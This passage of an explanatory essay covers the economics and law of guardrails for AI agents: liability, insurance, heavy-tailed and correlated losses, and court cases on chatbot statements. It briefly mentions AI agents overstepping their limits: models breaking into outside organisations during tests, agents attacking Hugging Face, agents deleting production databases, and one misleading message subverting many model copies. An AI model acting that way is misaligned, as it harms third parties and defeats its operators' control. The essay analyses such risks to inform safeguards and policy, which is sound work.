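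The company should stop using the agent if the remaining harm costs more per task than the $4.35 each task earns before harm. If each harm costs $20,000, that means more than about one harm getting past the guardrail in every 4,600 tasks. The company could decide beforehand to withdraw the agent if two such harms occur in the first 4,000 tasks. This rule has only about a 2% chance of withdrawing the agent by mistake if the guardrail works as planned. If the guardrail does nothing, the company has a 59% chance of withdrawing the agent within those 4,000 tasks.

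Few companies have rules for when to stop an AI project. IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 2,002 technology executives, in which 31% had guidelines for when an AI pilot should not go into production and 17% had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in use. Companies with such guidelines were more than twice as likely to be among those Gartner rated most successful with AI, though well-run companies may simply be more likely both to have guidelines and to succeed with AI.

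## Rare disasters and losses borne by others

The comparison between a guarded agent, an unguarded agent and no agent includes all the harm from each incident, whoever suffers it. A company making the comparison itself is likely to count only what it has to pay, and to estimate that from its own past incidents. Both habits can make a guardrail look less worthwhile than it is.

### When outsiders bear most of the loss

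In the earlier example, a company has 10,000 tasks, and an unguarded agent causes a $20,000 loss in one task in 2,000. Suppose the company bears only $2,000 of each loss. For example, the agent might send customers' records to a stranger, and the company pays $2,000 in refunds while the customers lose $18,000 to fraud.

| Choice | Company | Outsiders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
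| Unguarded agent | gains $40,000 | lose $90,000 | lose $50,000 |
| Guarded agent | gains $12,500 | lose $9,000 | gain $3,500 |

The company earns $27,500 more without the guardrail, so it leaves the guardrail out, and outsiders lose an extra $81,000. It would choose the guardrail out of self-interest only if it bore at least about $8,100 of each loss. Even with the guardrail, outsiders lose $9,000 unless someone compensates them.

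A company has some reason to protect customers who know about the risk, because they can take their business elsewhere. That reason doesn't extend to outsiders, such as the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, which had no say in how Anthropic ran its tests.

Courts can change the company's calculation by making it compensate the people it harms. If it had to pay the full $20,000 each time, its own results would match the last column of the table, and it would choose the guarded agent. But this works only if the victims notice the harm, can show who caused it, and sue a company that can afford to pay.

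### Companies that can't pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies injurers who can't pay the full damages a court might order. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. They therefore take too little care and take up risky activities they should have avoided.

Suppose a startup's agent has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm this year, and a $5,000 guardrail would cut the chance to 2%. The guardrail would avert $8,000 of harm on average, so it is worth having. But a startup with only $30,000 can't pay more than that in penalties, so the guardrail would save it only $2,400 on average, and it won't install it. If the agent brings in $4,000 a year, the startup will still run it, because its expected penalty is only $3,000, even though the expected harm is $10,000.

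Whether the guardrail is worthwhile depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court treats the guardrail as the required care, installing it frees the startup from liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. In this example, the guardrail is worthwhile for a startup with more than $50,000 under negligence, but only for one with more than $62,500 under strict liability. (Like Shavell's model, these figures don't account for the fact that money spent on care is no longer there for victims to claim.) Neither rule makes the guardrail worthwhile for the startup with $30,000. However, a careful company pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so it may run an agent whose remaining harm exceeds its value.

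Companies like this have little reason to buy insurance. If the startup bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

A law could require the insurance. If the insurer can verify the guardrail, a fair premium falls from $10,000 to $2,000, and the startup saves $8,000 by spending $5,000. It would also stop running an agent that brings in only $4,000, because insurance and the guardrail together cost $7,000. If the insurer can't verify the guardrail, the premium is the same either way and the startup has no reason to install one. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance can then leave a company taking less care than it would with no insurance, because an uninsured company at least risks its own assets.

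The other remedies he considers also have drawbacks. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets would exclude those that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. A regulator could prescribe guardrails directly, but it would then have to foresee which ones an agent needs, which is the same problem the company has.

### Losses with a heavy tail

A company with plenty of money can still go wrong by estimating the average loss from its own records. Some losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare but common enough to dominate the average. The Pareto distribution is a simple example. If m is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rarer, then:

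```
chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α,   for x at or above m
average loss = αm/(α − 1),                if α is above 1
```

Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and α is 1.1. Half of all incidents cost less than about $1,900, but the average is $11,000. Losses above $1 million occur in about 1 incident in 2,000, yet they account for half of that average, because a loss ten times as large is only about 12.6 times as rare.

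After 1,000 incidents, the company still has a 61% chance of never having had a loss above $1 million. In that case, the average loss in its records will be about $5,500, half the true average of $11,000. For 10,000 tasks, the guarded agent is better only when the average loss is above about $8,100, so the company would wrongly leave its agent unguarded. Even recording 1,000 incidents would take two million tasks if the agent causes harm once in 2,000 tasks.

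Fitting a curve to the records doesn't help much. If α were 1.05 instead of 1.1, the typical incident would hardly change, but the average would nearly double to $21,000. At α = 1 or below, the formula has no finite average. Real losses do have a limit, but the average then depends mostly on the size of the largest possible loss, which nobody has observed.

A limited ability to pay makes the error worse. A company with $1 million can't lose more than that in one incident, so even if it knew the distribution of losses perfectly, it would count an average loss of about $6,000 and ignore the losses it couldn't pay.

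Nobody knows whether losses from agents have a heavy tail, but it is plausible, since the same short command can delete a cache or a company's production database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists incident data and catastrophe models among the things insurers need to cover agents sustainably.

### Copies that fail together

The size of a disaster also depends on whether agents fail independently. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million to their agent. If the failures are independent, about one company a year will have a loss, and an insurer with $10 million could almost always pay every claim.

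Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that makes every copy fail in the same year. Each company's risk and the average total loss of $1 million a year are unchanged. But the companies lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the remaining year, when the insurer could pay only 1% of the claims.

A clean record is also much weaker evidence of safety when agents share a flaw. A year without a failure at 1,000 companies then provides about as much evidence as one year at one company, rather than 1,000 years. Real agents probably fall somewhere between sharing every flaw and sharing none. Companies that use the same model give it different tools and guardrails, but an attacker who finds a message that misleads one copy can send it to the others.

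### Precaution and expected value

One response to rare disasters is strict precaution, which means not using an agent that could cause a catastrophe until someone has shown that it won't. This needs no estimate of probability and has some appeal when the harm would be irreversible. But almost any agent with a command line and internet access could conceivably do something terrible, and nobody can show that it won't, so strict precaution would forbid most open-ended agents, including very useful ones. It could even make disasters more likely. For example, it could rule out an agent that watches a hospital's servers and might stop an attack that a tired employee would miss.

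The main alternative is expected value, which compares the expected loss with the benefit, but the probability of a rare disaster is hard to estimate. The guarded agent in the example earns $3.35 per task before its fixed cost. A possible $1 billion disaster would cancel this if its chance were higher than about 1 in 300 million per task. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 900 million runs without a disaster to show that the chance is lower. If one expert estimates the chance at 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $100 per task and the company should drop the agent. At another expert's estimate of 1 in 10 billion, the expected loss is 10 cents and the company should go ahead. No affordable test could show which expert is right.

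As a precaution, limiting the possible loss seems better than forbidding the agent. If separate backups and restricted access hold the worst loss to $1 million, the critical probability rises to about 1 in 300,000. A tester would need 900,000 clean runs to show that the risk is below that level, which a large vendor could manage. The owner then doesn't have to guess at a tiny probability, but does have to trust that the limit will hold, and OpenAI's isolation failed in July 2026.

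### Who answers for an AI system

In recent cases, courts have refused to let companies deny responsibility for what their AI systems tell people. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the customer C$812.02 (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

A German court reached a similar conclusion on 12 May 2026. A consumer association had sued Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, because its website chatbot falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible for the chatbot's statements regardless of the data used to train it, and found that the chatbot was not a third party. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen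 e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the judgment wasn't final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Later that month, a Munich court held Google directly liable for an AI summary in its search results that wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. Google argued that users could check the sources themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly, but Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument. Accepting it would have left readers to do the checking and the publisher to bear the harm from errors. Google said it would appeal.

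All three cases concern false statements, and a court might treat a case differently if an agent deleted data or broke into a system. Two ended in orders to stop making a claim. Such orders cost a company much less than paying for a destroyed database would. But a company that can't blame its chatbot for a false statement will probably find it hard to blame its agent for a harmful action.

### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

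Until recently, many companies could hope that their ordinary business insurance would cover accidents caused by AI. American insurers can now add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures people or damages property. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes harm to someone's reputation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. The definition of generative AI in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any model that is trained on data and can create text or code, so it would include the language model in an agent.

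The exclusions are optional, but a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) has seen insurers file more and more requests to use them. A company without cover must bear its own losses, so it has more reason to pay for guardrails if it has assets to protect. If it has few assets, its victims may go uncompensated because there is no insurer to pay them.

The law firm Stewarts argues in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that cyber insurance may well cover a company attacked by someone else's agent, because typical policies pay for unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it. The company that ran the agent is less likely to be covered for claims against it. Its cyber policy may not extend to attacks on others, and its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the company itself. If only the victim's insurer pays, the agent's operator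 still has little financial reason to prevent further attacks.

Some insurers now sell policies written for AI. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. It is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, and it may cover misdirected payments and runaway usage charges.

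The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, combines insurance with a safety standard and independent audits in which testers try to make the agent leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of the insurance reflects how safe the system is. Pricing this way follows Shavell's model, since the insurer can observe at least some of the customer's care. But an audit covers only the agent as it was when tested. A customer could later change the model or switch off an irritating guardrail, so the insurer would also need to keep monitoring the agent.

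These policies are too small for a disaster. Munich Re, a reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells insurance and so has an interest in a high estimate, but even 1% of that figure would be 20 times Munich Re's limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that such risks may need a fund shared by the leading developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if the disaster happens) or government support.

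### What "foreseeable" can require

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, take suitable measures, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and update the analysis with what happens in use. Parliament and the member states have postponed these duties through an amendment that the National Law Review reports entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only frees disk space would not normally be subject to these duties.

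No provider can list every way an open-ended agent might fail, so a "reasonably foreseeable" standard can't require that. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem by asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him. Britain's highest court held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, although nobody could have predicted the explosion. By the same reasoning, a company should foresee that an agent with full access to a database might delete it, even if the company can't predict why.

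Earlier incidents help show which harms a company should have foreseen. Once other companies have publicly lost databases to agents, a company can hardly call that kind of loss unforeseeable.

Two German decisions on Google's search summaries suggest what else a court might expect, although neither was decided on foreseeability. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the Hamburg court didn't hold Google liable for every error, but required it to react once a company had shown that a statement was false. The Munich court said Google could have compared its summary with its sources. According to PPC Land, Google didn't do this even after the publisher had complained three times. Acting on a specific warning and running an available check both take far less foresight than predicting the error. OpenAI also had warnings in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

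Holding companies liable only for foreseeable failures can discourage them from looking for failures, because a record of near misses could later be used to show that they knew about the danger. Article 9 reduces this problem by requiring companies to look. Strict liability avoids it, because companies also pay for failures they did not foresee and can weigh the cost of another month of testing against the cost of the accidents it might prevent. But strict liability gives companies with few assets less reason to take care than negligence does, so it would work best alongside compulsory insurance from insurers who can check the guardrails.
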